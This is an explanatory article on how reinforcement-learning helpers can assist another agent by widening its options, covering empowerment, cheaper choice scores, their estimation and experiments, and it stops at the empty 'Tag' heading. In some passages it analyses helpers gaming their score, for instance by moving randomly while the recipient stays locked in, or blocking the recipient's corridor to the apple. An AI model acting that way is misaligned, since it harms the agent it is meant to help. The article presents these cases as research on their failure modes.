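# Helping other agents without knowing their goals: option counts, reachable-state entropy and attainable value as stand-ins for empowerment

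## Why help another agent by widening its options?

Artificial agents often act alongside people or other artificial agents whose goals they do not know. In one line of research in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards, an agent (the helper) learns to assist another (the recipient) without knowing its goals, by preserving or increasing the recipient's options for what to do next. Much of the technical work goes into finding a measure of these options that takes little enough computation to use in training.

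*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) gives a small example of helping another agent by widening its options. On a grid, a door separates the recipient from an apple that only the recipient can collect. The door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper isn't told that the recipient wants the apple. But the recipient can reach more cells when the door is open, so a helper that scores the recipient's options has reason to stand on the switch.

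The assumption is that agents with quite different goals need many of the same things to achieve them, and that the ability to reach many future states is among the most general of these. Franzmeyer and colleagues concede that this assumption can fail for a particular goal.

### Inferring the goal instead

The more established way to help is to work out what the recipient wants. In an assistance game, the standard formal model, helper and recipient share a reward function that only the recipient knows at the start, so the helper has to infer it from what the recipient does. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) lists the usual problems with this inference: people may pursue their goals poorly, not know their goals, or change their minds.

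Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested how well a helper does when its list of candidate goals is wrong or too long. In their simulation, four heavy blocks hem in a person in the middle of a grid, and the helper can move the blocks. A goal-inference helper keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it after every move the person makes. When it had two candidates and one was the true goal, the person reached that goal in all 100 trials. The rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was the true goal, and to 50% when every cell was a candidate, even though that list included the true goal. A helper that instead raised the person's empowerment, a measure of control over the environment, succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps on average, against 2.57 for goal inference with the short, correct list.

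In every failure, the helper was unsure or mistaken about the goal and pushed a block onto it. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the helper nothing new to learn from, so nothing changed until the run reached its 1,000-step limit. With the person in a corner behind two blocks, goal inference failed in at most 10% of trials. These failures are rather artificial, since a real person would probably shove at the block or complain, and a designer could add a rule for runs where nothing happens. But in other settings too, a helper acting on the wrong goal can probably block the right one.

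The objection that there are too many possible goals has held up less well. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft with over 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, where earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. With a simulated builder, the assistant cut the builder's block placements and removals from about 200 to 158 and built 27% of the house itself. Real participants also needed fewer actions. The task is easier because houses resemble one another, so an outline on the ground already reveals a lot about the finished house. The method also needs a good model of how people build.

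So a large goal set is less of an obstacle to inferring someone's goal than it seemed in 2020, at least where the goals have structure. The case for widening options now rests more on goals missing from the set and on people whose goals change too quickly to infer. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts from the second problem and considers a wide range of possible human goals instead of guessing the current one.

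### States, rewards and bits

The usual model for two agents in one environment is a Markov game, illustrated here with the door grid. A state is a full description of the situation, so a grid with ten free cells that two agents can't share has 90 states. An action is what an agent does in one step, here moving in one of four directions or staying put. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, such as 0.7 for stepping right and 0.3 for staying. At every step both agents act at once, each receives a reward, and the next state depends on both actions. The recipient's reward is 1 for the apple and 0 otherwise, while the helper's reward is a score of the recipient's options and doesn't include apples. Agents learn to maximise the sum of their future rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, an apple two steps away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

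Two quantities from information theory do most of the scoring. Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy. In an example from Belikov's *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another. For an action $A$ and the next state $S'$,

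$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

where the last term is the uncertainty about $S'$ that remains once the action is known. Take an agent in the middle of a grid that picks one of four moves at random. Its next cell has 2 bits of entropy, knowing the move removes all of it, and the mutual information is 2 bits. Now suppose a gale blows the agent to a random neighbouring cell whatever it does. The next cell still has 2 bits of entropy, but the move carries no information about it, so the mutual information is 0.

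### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, identify two problems with the obvious measure of a recipient's options, the number of actions it can take: different actions can lead to the same result, and the same action can lead to different results. Du and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a robot that controls four doors, A to D, and a person who wants to get through C. Door A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C, so opening all four doors gives the person no more control than opening only B and C.

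Klyubin and colleagues borrowed their answer from the theory of communication. They treated an agent's next $n$ actions as a message and the agent's sensor reading $n$ steps later as the received signal. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information the message could carry:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\, S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s)$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, where $n is the look-ahead horizon, and $S_{t+n}$ is the state $n$ steps later. States can stand in for sensor readings when the agent observes the full state. The maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a^n)$ on action sequences. An agent's empowerment is zero if its actions make no difference that it can perceive.

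The maximising distribution is only a measuring device. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, stress this for a human working with a robot: it scores the state and is no prediction of what the human will do. They also let the human react to events along the way, where the formula above fixes all $n$ actions in advance, and that can only raise the score. And they write down how the robot gets into the calculation. The human's channel averages over the robot's actions under the robot's policy,

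$$p_{\pi_r}(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)$$

with $a_h$ the human's action, $a_r$ the robot's and $\pi_r$ the robot's policy. The same human in the same state therefore has more or less empowerment depending on how the robot behaves, which is what gives a helper something to improve.

In a deterministic world the formula collapses to something much simpler. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, give the derivation. If every action sequence has exactly one outcome, then $H(S_{t+n} \mid A^n)$ is zero, and the mutual information is just the entropy of the final state. Entropy is highest when all reachable final states are equally likely. The agent can always arrange that, by picking one sequence for each final state and choosing among them with equal probability. So

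$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \log_2 (\text{number of states reachable in } n \text{ steps})$$

Suppose the recipient's room has four cells, opening the door adds four more, and the horizon is long enough to reach them all. The recipient has log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits when the door is shut and log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits when the helper is on the switch.

Salge and colleagues show the same calculation for a 10 × 10 maze, where an agent with five actions looks five steps ahead. It has 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125 sequences to choose from, but empowerment ranges only from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or between 11 and 46 distinct reachable cells. If the agent looks 100 steps ahead, it can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores the same.

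### What an agent could do and what it does

Empowerment measures what an agent could do. Effective empowerment is the same mutual information, computed under the policy the agent actually follows instead of maximised. It never exceeds empowerment and can be far lower. In the eight-cell example, a recipient that always walks right has zero effective empowerment however many doors are open, because actions that never vary carry no information. If it tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between two routes that end in different cells, its effective empowerment is 1 bit. Its empowerment is 3 bits in both cases.

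*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiker to distinguish empowerment from effective empowerment. A hiker seeking empowerment climbs to the peak, from which many trails lead down, while one maximising effective empowerment sets off down the trails. Ji, Levine and colleagues remark that people sometimes conflate the two. For example, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) defines effective empowerment correctly, but illustrates it with two agents in locked rooms, one with a key and one without. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues write that the agent with the key scores higher even if it chooses not to leave. That is true of empowerment, but under their own formula for effective empowerment, an agent that never uses its key gets no credit for the rooms beyond.

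Effective empowerment is appealing partly because it is practical to estimate. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that samples of current behaviour are enough, with no need to search for a better policy. The measure also steers help towards things the person is already trying to do. But if the person has given up on a locked door, unlocking it does not raise the score, at least until they try the door again.

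### Why empowerment is expensive

The first computational burden is the maximisation. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. It then computes how far each sequence's distribution of outcomes lies from the average over all sequences, shifts probability towards the sequences that differ most, and repeats until the probabilities settle. This is quick once the outcome distributions are known. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) applies the algorithm to a small grid world with two food sources, where about 50 rounds usually suffice for a state.

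Empowerment is hard to compute because the algorithm needs the outcome distribution of every possible action sequence, and each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of actions. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences at five steps, nearly 10 million at ten and about 95 trillion at twenty. The computation must also be repeated for every state. Ordinary value functions, which give the expected future reward from each state, can be computed using the values of neighbouring states, but empowerment can't. For continuous states and actions, there is no general algorithm, only approximations.

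Empowerment is easier to compute in deterministic worlds, where counting distinct end states is enough. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) introduces a way to estimate that count from a sparse sample of action sequences. Du and colleagues did much the same in their grid, using 1,000 sampled trajectories.

The second burden is that learning methods tend to need a simulator, as Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024) explain in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*. To score one set of skills from one state, the agent has to run many skills and see where each ends up. To find the best set, it has to repeat this for many slightly different policies, potentially thousands in the leading method, and for many starting states. No agent can gather that much experience in a real environment before each update.

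Both problems are worse for a helper. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that to estimate another agent's empowerment, the helper must know which actions that agent has and have privileged access to a simulator. The helper can observe where the recipient went, but not where the action sequences it never tried would have led. The recipient's channel also changes whenever the helper's policy does, so estimates become outdated as the helper learns.

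Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the enumeration by training a neural network to guess, from the start and end states, which actions the agent took. Writing $q$ for the probability that the network gives to the actual sequence,

$$I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A^n \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A^n \mid s, S_{t+n})\right]$$

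The two sides are equal when the network's guesses match the true probabilities. The right-hand side needs only samples of experience, not a table of transition probabilities, but it is a lower bound, and how far it falls below the true value depends on how well the network guesses. For the agent with four moves, a perfect network gives 2 + 0 = 2 bits. An untrained network that assigns each move a probability of one quarter gives 2 − 2 = 0 bits for the same options, so a low value can mean either that the agent has few options or that the network guesses poorly.

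Maximising the bound over ways of choosing actions can also be ill-posed. In Gaussian models, for instance, the variances can grow without limit, so Mohamed and Rezende had to constrain the entropy of the actions. Du and colleagues judged such methods too computationally demanding for training with a person in the loop.

Some of this is getting easier to compute. Levy and colleagues replaced the simulator with a model that predicts only a compressed summary of the final state, and found skill sets as large as those from the leading simulator-based method. But they measured an agent's own skills, and did not study using the score as a reward for choosing where to go. As of October 2026, Ji and colleagues knew of no work that maximises empowerment itself at scale in high-dimensional continuous settings. The methods that do scale mostly maximise effective empowerment or something close to it.

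### The cheaper scores

Each substitute drops part of the empowerment formula. Discrete choice counts the states that the recipient can reach within the look-ahead horizon. Entropic choice is the entropy of the recipient's future state, and immediate choice is the entropy of its policy over the next action. For continuous worlds, Du and colleagues simulate random runs and take the variance of the end states. Attainable value is the return that an agent could get from its current state, averaged over a sample of possible goals, and uses no information theory. Individual power, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare with empowerment, adds up the recipient's chances of attaining each goal in a family if it were pursuing that goal. An exponent sets how much weight a few near-certain goals get relative to many uncertain ones.

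## How can another agent's choice be counted or measured by entropy?

Franzmeyer and colleagues give formulas for discrete choice, entropic choice and immediate choice. None requires a search for the best way to act, and a helper can estimate all three kinds of choice by watching what the recipient does.

### Counting states and weighting them

Discrete choice is the number of different states in which the recipient has some chance of being after $n$ steps:

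$$\mathrm{DC}_n(s) = \left|\{s' : P(S_{t+n}=s' \mid S_t=s) > 0\}\right|$$

The vertical bars stand for the size of the set. A state that the recipient reaches once in a thousand runs adds as much to the count as one it reaches in half of them. If the world is deterministic and the recipient might take any action, empowerment is the logarithm of this count.

Whether a state has "some chance" of being reached depends on how the recipient behaves. Under the recipient's own policy, a room it never enters doesn't count, even if the door is open. Yang and colleagues avoid this by simulating a recipient that picks every action with equal probability and counting the distinct states in which the runs end. They describe this as a worst-case assumption for when the helper doesn't know the recipient's policy. With enough runs, the count approaches the number of physically reachable states, but the helper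 needs a simulator to produce the runs.

Entropic choice is the entropy of the recipient's state $n$ steps ahead:

$$\mathrm{EC}_n(s) = H(S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s) = -\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,\log_2 P(s' \mid s)$$

where $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability of being in $s'$ after $n$ steps. Suppose that when the door is open, the recipient ends up in one of four cells with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its discrete choice is 4, and its entropic choice is

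$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits}$$

When the door is closed, the other agent can reach only two cells, with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. Discrete choice falls to 2 and entropic choice to 0.81 bits, so the helper should open the door by either measure.

Four equally likely cells would have given 2 bits, and no distribution over four cells can give more. Galvin (2014), in *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting*, derives this from Jensen's inequality. The curve of the logarithm bends downwards, so the average of the logarithms of some numbers is at most the logarithm of their average. If we take the numbers to be $1/p(x)$ and weight each by $p(x)$, then for $N$ possible states

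$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)} \;\le\; \log_2 \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{1}{p(x)} = \log_2 N$$

Entropic choice therefore never exceeds the logarithm of discrete choice, and equals it only when every reachable state is equally likely. Raising 2 to the entropy in bits converts it back into a number of equally likely states. The recipient has the equivalent of 2<sup>1.75</sup>, or about 3.4, equally likely cells when the door is open, and about 1.75 cells when it is closed.

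Counting end states doesn't measure an agent's choice when positions are continuous. A hundred simulated runs will end in a hundred slightly different places whether the room is large or small, so the count only reflects the number of runs. Entropy is still defined for continuous positions, but it is harder to estimate. The variance of the simulated end states is a cruder alternative.

### From future states to the next action

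Immediate choice is the entropy of the recipient's policy in the current state:

$$\mathrm{IC}(s) = H(\pi_{\text{rec}}(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi_{\text{rec}}(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \pi_{\text{rec}}(a \mid s)$$

Franzmeyer and colleagues derive the entropy over actions from entropic choice by assuming that the look-ahead horizon is one step and that no two actions lead to the same next state. Each next state then corresponds to one action and has the same probability as that action, so the entropy over states equals the entropy over actions.

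The size of the error is easy to write down when the second assumption fails. For the recipient's action $A$ and the next state $S'$,

$$H(S') = H(A) + H(S' \mid A) - H(A \mid S')$$

The term $H(S' \mid A)$ measures the noise in the outcome and is zero if each action has one certain result. The uncertainty that remains about the action once the result is known is $H(A \mid S')$, which is zero if no two actions have the same result. Both terms are zero on an open grid. In a corner, a recipient that can move in four directions or stay put remains in place if it stays or walks into either wall. If it picks all five actions equally often, its immediate choice is log<sub>2</sub> 5 = 2.32 bits, the same as in the middle of the room. But it remains in place with probability 3/5 and reaches each of two neighbouring cells with probability 1/5, so its one-step entropic choice is only 1.37 bits. If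 the recipient learns not to walk into walls, the two scores agree again, because staying put is then the only action it takes that leaves it in place.

Immediate choice is the entropy of the recipient's policy, not the number of legal moves. Suppose a recipient in an open field takes one of its five actions with probability 0.96 and each of the others with probability 0.01. It has 0.32 bits of immediate choice. In a dead end with two legal moves, it would have 1 bit if it chose between them by tossing a coin. So the score can fall because the recipient has settled on an action, even if its surroundings haven't changed. Entropic choice has the same property when it is computed under the recipient's own policy, and this property causes several of the cases in which these scores mislead a helper.

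### Leaving out the helper's own variety

In a Markov game, the state includes the helper's position as well as the recipient's, so entropic choice can count the helper's movement as choice for the recipient. Suppose the recipient is locked in a single cell while the helper moves at random and is equally likely to end up in any of four others. The entropy of the future state is 2 bits, all of it from the helper. A helper trained on this score could earn reward by moving at random while the recipient stays locked in.

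Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore condition the entropy on the helper's own actions over the same $n$ steps:

$$\mathrm{EC}_n(s) = H(S_{t+n} \mid A^n_{\text{help}},\, S_t = s)$$

The score is the entropy of the final state given the helper's sequence of actions, averaged over the sequences the helper might carry out and weighted by how likely each one is. In the locked-cell example, the sequence determines where the helper ends up and the recipient can't move, so the score is 0 bits.

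Even if the state leaves out the helper's position and records only where the recipient ends up, its entropy can still include the helper's choices. Say the recipient always walks towards the door, and the helper tosses a coin to decide whether to hold it open. The recipient ends up outside half the time, so its position has 1 bit of entropy, but that entropy comes from the helper's coin toss. Conditioning on the helper's action reduces the score to 0.

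The chain rule of entropy, which Galvin also proves, splits the conditioned score into two parts:

$$H(S_{t+n} \mid A^n_{\text{help}}, s) = H(S_{t+n}, A^n_{\text{help}} \mid s) - H(A^n_{\text{help}} \mid s)$$

The first part is the joint entropy of the final state and the helper's actions, and the second is the entropy of the helper's actions alone. If the recipient is equally likely to end up in any of four cells and the helper independently picks one of two moves at random, the score is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. If the helper picks among four moves instead, the score is 4 − 2, still 2 bits, so the helper gains nothing by being less predictable.

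The bound from counting still applies, so for any one sequence of helper actions, the entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of states reachable given that sequence. Conditioning can't raise entropy, so the conditioned score is never higher than the unconditioned one.

A simulation with a pet and a fence illustrates what happens when an agent's own variety is part of its reward. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, built agents with no task at all, which maximise the variety of their own future actions and states. At each step the agent's reward is on average

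$$\alpha\, H(A \mid s) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s, A)$$

where $A$ is now the agent's own action, $S'$ is the next state, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. In one environment the agent shares a grid with a pet that moves at random. A lever in one corner opens and closes a fence, which holds back the pet but not the agent. Since the agent's own moves have certain results, the second term comes entirely from the pet.

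With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the agent used the lever only as another way to vary its actions. It left the fence open about half the time, and the pet mostly stayed on the side where it began. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the fence was open nearly all the time, because the agent gave up the variety it could have gained by working the lever. By the chain rule, equal weights make the reward the joint entropy of the agent's action and the next state. Franzmeyer and colleagues in effect drop the action entropy and keep the entropy of the next state given the action. The theory of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues doesn't cover that case, because it requires $\alpha$ to be positive. The pet has no goals, so the simulation is evidence about how an agent trades its own variety against another's, but not about whether the other is better off.

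Conditioning on the helper's actions can make the score too low when the helper reacts to the recipient. Suppose the recipient chooses freely between two rooms and the helper then follows it. The helper's actions reveal which room the recipient chose, so conditioning on them leaves no uncertainty and the score is 0, even though the recipient had a choice worth 1 bit. In principle, the formula therefore counts against a helper that responds to what the recipient does during the horizon. The simplification that Franzmeyer and colleagues use for estimation avoids this problem.

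### What the helper maximises

The helper's reward at each step is the recipient's choice in the current state, and the helper learns the policy that maximises the discounted sum:

$$\pi^*_{\text{help}} = \arg\max_{\pi_{\text{help}}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, C(s_t)\right]$$

Here $C$ is discrete, entropic or immediate choice, and $\gamma$ is the helper's discount factor.

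In the door example, the helper collects 0.81 bits per step while the door is closed and 1.75 bits while it is open. With a discount factor of 0.9, and assuming for simplicity that these values don't change as the recipient moves, a helper that never goes near the switch collects a discounted total of 0.81/(1 − 0.9), or about 8.1. If the switch is three steps away, a helper that walks there and stays collects 0.81 for three steps and 1.75 from then on, for a discounted total of about 15.0. Walking to the switch is therefore better, even though the first steps bring no immediate gain.

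Discrete choice counts reachable states without taking a logarithm, which changes how a helper treats risk. Suppose the helper can either guarantee the recipient 8 reachable states or take a gamble that leaves it with 2 or 16, each with probability one half. The gamble has the higher average count, 9 against 8, so a helper trained on counts would take it. But its average entropy is lower, 2.5 bits against 3 when all the reachable states are equally likely, so a helper trained on entropy would choose the guarantee.

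### Estimating choice by watching

The helper doesn't know the probabilities in these formulas. In small environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues estimate them from observed frequencies. The helper records how often each state follows each other state and arranges the proportions in a transition matrix $T$:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of moves seen from state } i \text{ to state } j}{\text{number of moves seen from state } i}$$

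Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the probabilities two steps ahead, and the $n$th power $T^n$ gives them $n$ steps ahead. Suppose a recipient lives in a corridor of three cells, and the helper's records yield

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

From the first cell, the recipient stays half the time and moves to the second cell half the time. After two steps, its probabilities of being in the three cells are 0.375, 0.5 and 0.125, as given by the first row of $T^2$. All three are above zero, so the discrete choice is 3. The entropic choice is the entropy of the row, 1.41 bits.

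This takes much less computation than empowerment. To look eight steps ahead, the helper squares the matrix three times instead of considering all 390,625 eight-action sequences available to a recipient with five actions. The helper also doesn't need to know which actions the recipient has, since the matrix records only where the recipient went. However, this means the matrix captures only the recipient's habits.

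Raising the matrix to a power also assumes that the recipient's next move depends only on the current state, which isn't true of a recipient with a fixed destination. If it sometimes walks the corridor from left to right and sometimes from right to left, but never turns round, the middle row of $T$ gives both directions some probability. The matrix will therefore give it some probability of turning back, and overstate its variety.

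The recipient's chances still depend on what the helper does in the meantime, and tracking every helper sequence would bring back the rapid growth in cases that the matrix avoids. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead assume that the helper stays still for the $n$ steps. This leaves only one helper sequence to condition on, with zero entropy. It also reduces the matrix for the ten-cell grid, which has 90 states and so 8,100 entries, to ten 9 × 9 tables, one for each helper position, with 810 entries in all.

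The assumption does little harm in the door example. A helper one step from the switch scores too low, because the score is computed as if the door will stay closed, but the score rises as soon as the helper takes that step. The assumption matters more in a narrow passage, where a helper that is about to step aside counts as an obstacle for the whole horizon. Separately, Yang and colleagues point out that these measures treat the recipient's future as depending only on its own actions, which is false once a bystander can get in its way.

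### Too few observations

A helper that has seen little of the recipient will tend to underestimate how much choice the recipient has. Its count of reachable states will be too low if it misses rare ones. For example, a state that the recipient reaches with probability 1/8 is missing from a sample of ten runs about 26% of the time. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) gives a short proof that entropy computed from observed frequencies is also too low on average. With $K$ possible states and $N$ independent samples, the shortfall is about $(K-1)/(2N)$ nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts this to bits.

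With 20 samples of the recipient's final cell, the entropy estimate is too low by about 0.11 bits for the four cells reachable with the door open and 0.04 bits for the two reachable with it closed. Because the shortfall is larger when there are more options, the benefit of opening the door is estimated at 0.87 bits instead of 0.94. This error is small, but it grows quickly when there are more states than samples, which *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) describes as increasingly common in applications of entropy. Statisticians have several corrections, such as the Miller–Madow estimator, which uses the number of states seen so far to approximate the shortfall and add it back.

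If the helper has seen the recipient leave a state only once, that state's row in the transition matrix has a single entry of 1, so the recipient appears to have no choice there. A helper that relied on such a row might avoid the situations it knows least about.

Large or continuous state spaces can't be listed in a table, so entropy is often estimated from the distances between samples. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses this type of score to make agents explore. Each agent's reward is $\log(d+1)$, where $d$ is the distance from its current observation to the $k$th nearest one earlier in the episode. One could apply the same idea to samples of the recipient's final state. But distance-based estimates lose accuracy when they cover several agents' observations jointly, because the space of combinations grows so fast.

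### Learning the recipient's policy

For large state spaces, Franzmeyer and colleagues propose measuring immediate choice, which avoids estimating future states. The helper needs only the recipient's policy, which it can predict by training a neural network on the recipient's past behaviour. They cite *A Deep Policy Inference Q-Network for Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), in which a network learns to predict another agent's next action from several steps of observations. The network's final layer gives a probability for every action, and the entropy of those probabilities estimates immediate choice.

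*TransAM* (2025) reviews several later methods of this kind. Some need only the observing agent's own history of observations and actions. In one that *Shapley Machine* (2025) describes, one network compresses that history into a short list of numbers, and a second turns the list into a probability distribution over the other agents' next actions. A helper could compute the entropy of that distribution directly.

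However, a network can predict the recipient's likelier action correctly and still estimate entropy badly. Suppose the recipient goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. A network that assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 still picks the likelier action, but its entropy estimate is 0.47 bits. A network that has learned nothing about a state may assign equal probabilities to every action, which gives the maximum entropy. It then overestimates the recipient's choice in unfamiliar states, the opposite of the error produced by the sparse transition matrix.

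The network also measures the helper's uncertainty about the recipient's action, which can differ from the entropy of the recipient's policy. Consider a recipient that always walks straight to its goal, which is an apple on the left in half of all runs and a pear on the right in the other half. Given its goal, the recipient's policy has zero entropy at the fork. But a helper that doesn't know the goal can't predict the turn, so its network will give an entropy of 1 bit. For a helper meant to serve many possible goals, this may even be the better number, since it gives the helper a reason to keep both paths open.

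Franzmeyer and colleagues avoided these difficulties in their larger experiments by computing immediate choice directly from the recipient's actual policy. Those results therefore don't show how well a helper would do if it had to learn the policy by watching.

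## Do agents rewarded for another's choice help it?

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained helpers on these scores in two small grids, a foraging game, a game of tag and a resource-sharing task. With suitable settings, the helpers did about as well as helpers trained on the recipient's own reward, and in tag they did much better. But a helper in one grid blocked the recipient's way to its goal when the settings were unsuitable.

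In the grids, foraging and tag, the recipient first learned to pursue its goal. The researchers then froze its policy and trained the helper using the recipient's choice as the reward. They judged the helper by how well the recipient did, not by how much choice it gave the recipient.

### Opening a door

The first grid has the door, the switch and the apple. Before training a helper, Franzmeyer and colleagues put a randomly moving recipient in a similar grid and computed its choice in every cell. Discrete, entropic and immediate choice gave similar maps. Cells far from walls scored high, and the end of a narrow corridor scored lowest.

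They then trained helpers with look-ahead horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. With long horizons and the higher discount factor, the helper walked to the switch and stayed there, and the recipient got its apple. With short horizons and the lower discount factor, the helper did nothing useful and the recipient never got through.

It makes sense that the horizon and the discount factor both matter. With a one-step horizon, opening the door gives the recipient only one more reachable cell, and only when the recipient is right next to the door. The discount factor matters because the helper has to walk to the switch before the recipient gains anything. If the walk takes three steps, a gain at the end of it is worth 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or 34% of its size, with the higher discount factor, and 0.1% with the lower one. In an exact calculation, even 0.1% would be enough,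 since the helper isn't penalized for walking. But the helper learns its values by trial and error, and a difference that small is probably hard to distinguish from noise.

### Blocking a corridor

In the second grid, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a dead-end corridor. The recipient can get the apple alone if the helper keeps out of the way. With the higher discount factor, the helper did so when horizons were long, but when they were short it stood at the entrance to the corridor and kept the recipient out.

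A smaller layout shows how this happens. A room of 3 × 3 cells has a three-cell corridor leading off the middle of one side, with an apple in the last corridor cell. The recipient is in the room, next to the corridor, and will walk to the apple and stay there if it can. The helper can stand in a far corner of the room or in the first cell of the corridor. Its reward is the recipient's discrete choice, and the horizon is one step.

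If the helper is in the corner, the recipient starts with five reachable cells: its own, three neighbours in the room and the first corridor cell. Once in the corridor, it can only go forward, go back or stay, so the count falls to three. At the apple it can only go back or stay, so the count is two from then on. If the helper blocks the corridor instead, the recipient waits outside with four reachable cells. Blocking therefore lowers the helper's reward by one cell at the first step and raises it by one or two cells at every later step.

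With a discount factor of 0.7, the total is 10.9 for staying in the corner and 13.3 for blocking, so the helper blocks. With a discount factor of 0.1, later steps hardly count, so the totals are 5.3 and 4.4 and the helper stays in its corner. This helper is harmless only because it discounts later steps so heavily, and the same discounting can stop it from opening a door.

A longer horizon removes the reason to block. Someone standing at the apple can walk back out, and a score that looks far enough ahead includes the cells of the room as well as those of the corridor. The totals for the small layout, with a discount factor of 0.7, are:

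| Look-ahead horizon | Helper in the corner | Helper blocks the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10.9 | 13.3 |
| 3 steps | 26.0 | 30.0 |
| 4 steps | 31.6 | 30.0 |
| 6 steps | 36.7 | 30.0 |

In six steps, an agent can reach any free cell from any other. The recipient can therefore reach 11 cells wherever it goes, or nine if the helper shuts it out of the corridor.

Franzmeyer and colleagues propose making both the horizon and the discount factor large enough, which worked in both of their grids. In the small layout, though, only the longer horizon helps. If the discount factor rises from 0.7 to 0.9 with a horizon of four steps, the helper goes back to blocking, by 90 to 80, because the recipient's long stay at the apple now counts for more. A designer who raised only the discount factor to get the door opened could therefore cause the blocking.

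Franzmeyer and colleagues compare choosing these settings to tuning the temperature in single-agent reinforcement learning, which controls how much weight an agent gives to keeping its own behaviour varied. But designers usually tune a temperature by checking which value earns the most reward. Here they would have to check whether the recipient got its apple, which requires knowing that it wanted the apple. They could instead set the horizon from the layout, for instance to the length of the longest way out of any dead end. This requires a map but no knowledge of goals. It also fails if the recipient wants to go somewhere it can't come back from, because no horizon makes the options it gave up reachable again.

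### The comparison with an empowerment-based assistant

Franzmeyer and colleagues used the same two grids to test Du and colleagues' assistant, which scores the recipient's options by the spread of simulated end states. It opened the door with horizons of two to five steps but kept clear of the corridor only with horizons of one or two, so it got both grids right only with a horizon of two. A helper trained on choice got both right with long horizons and the higher discount factor.

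This is an advantage because a designer who doesn't know the recipient's goal can more safely choose a long horizon than exactly two steps. But the evidence comes from two small layouts, each with one goal and a yes-or-no outcome, and both methods block the corridor under some settings. Franzmeyer and colleagues left this assistant out of their larger experiments because it needs a simulator and a lot of computation, so there is no comparison of the two approaches in foraging or tag.

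*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also criticises the spread of end states, because it is hard to scale up and because a larger spread doesn't necessarily help people reach their goals. The second criticism also applies to counts of reachable cells, as the blocked corridor shows.

### Foraging

Level-based foraging is a standard test of cooperation, played on a grid with apples. In the version that Franzmeyer and colleagues used, the two agents can pick an apple only when both stand beside it at the same time. They trained a pair of agents that shared the reward for each apple, then froze one agent's policy and made it the recipient. They trained the helper from scratch, rewarding it for the recipient's immediate choice and not for apples.

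They first checked whether immediate choice is related to how well the recipient does. The recipient's immediate choice averaged 55.3% of the maximum in play where it earned a lot, compared with 19.1% where it earned little.

In this game, the recipient was less decided about what to do when things were going well, so its score and its reward rose together. Perhaps several good moves are usually open to it then, but the averages don't show why. The result is some reason to use one measure in place of the other, though a recipient with a different policy could show the opposite pattern. With an apple in reach and a partner in place, for example, it might know exactly what to do, which would give it a low score.

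The recipient earned almost as much with a helper trained on immediate choice as with one trained directly on the recipient's reward. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the approach can produce cooperation, because the helper must repeatedly go to the right side of the right apple at the right time without ever being rewarded for an apple. It can't succeed just by standing aside, or by holding one position as it does in the door grid.

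### Tag

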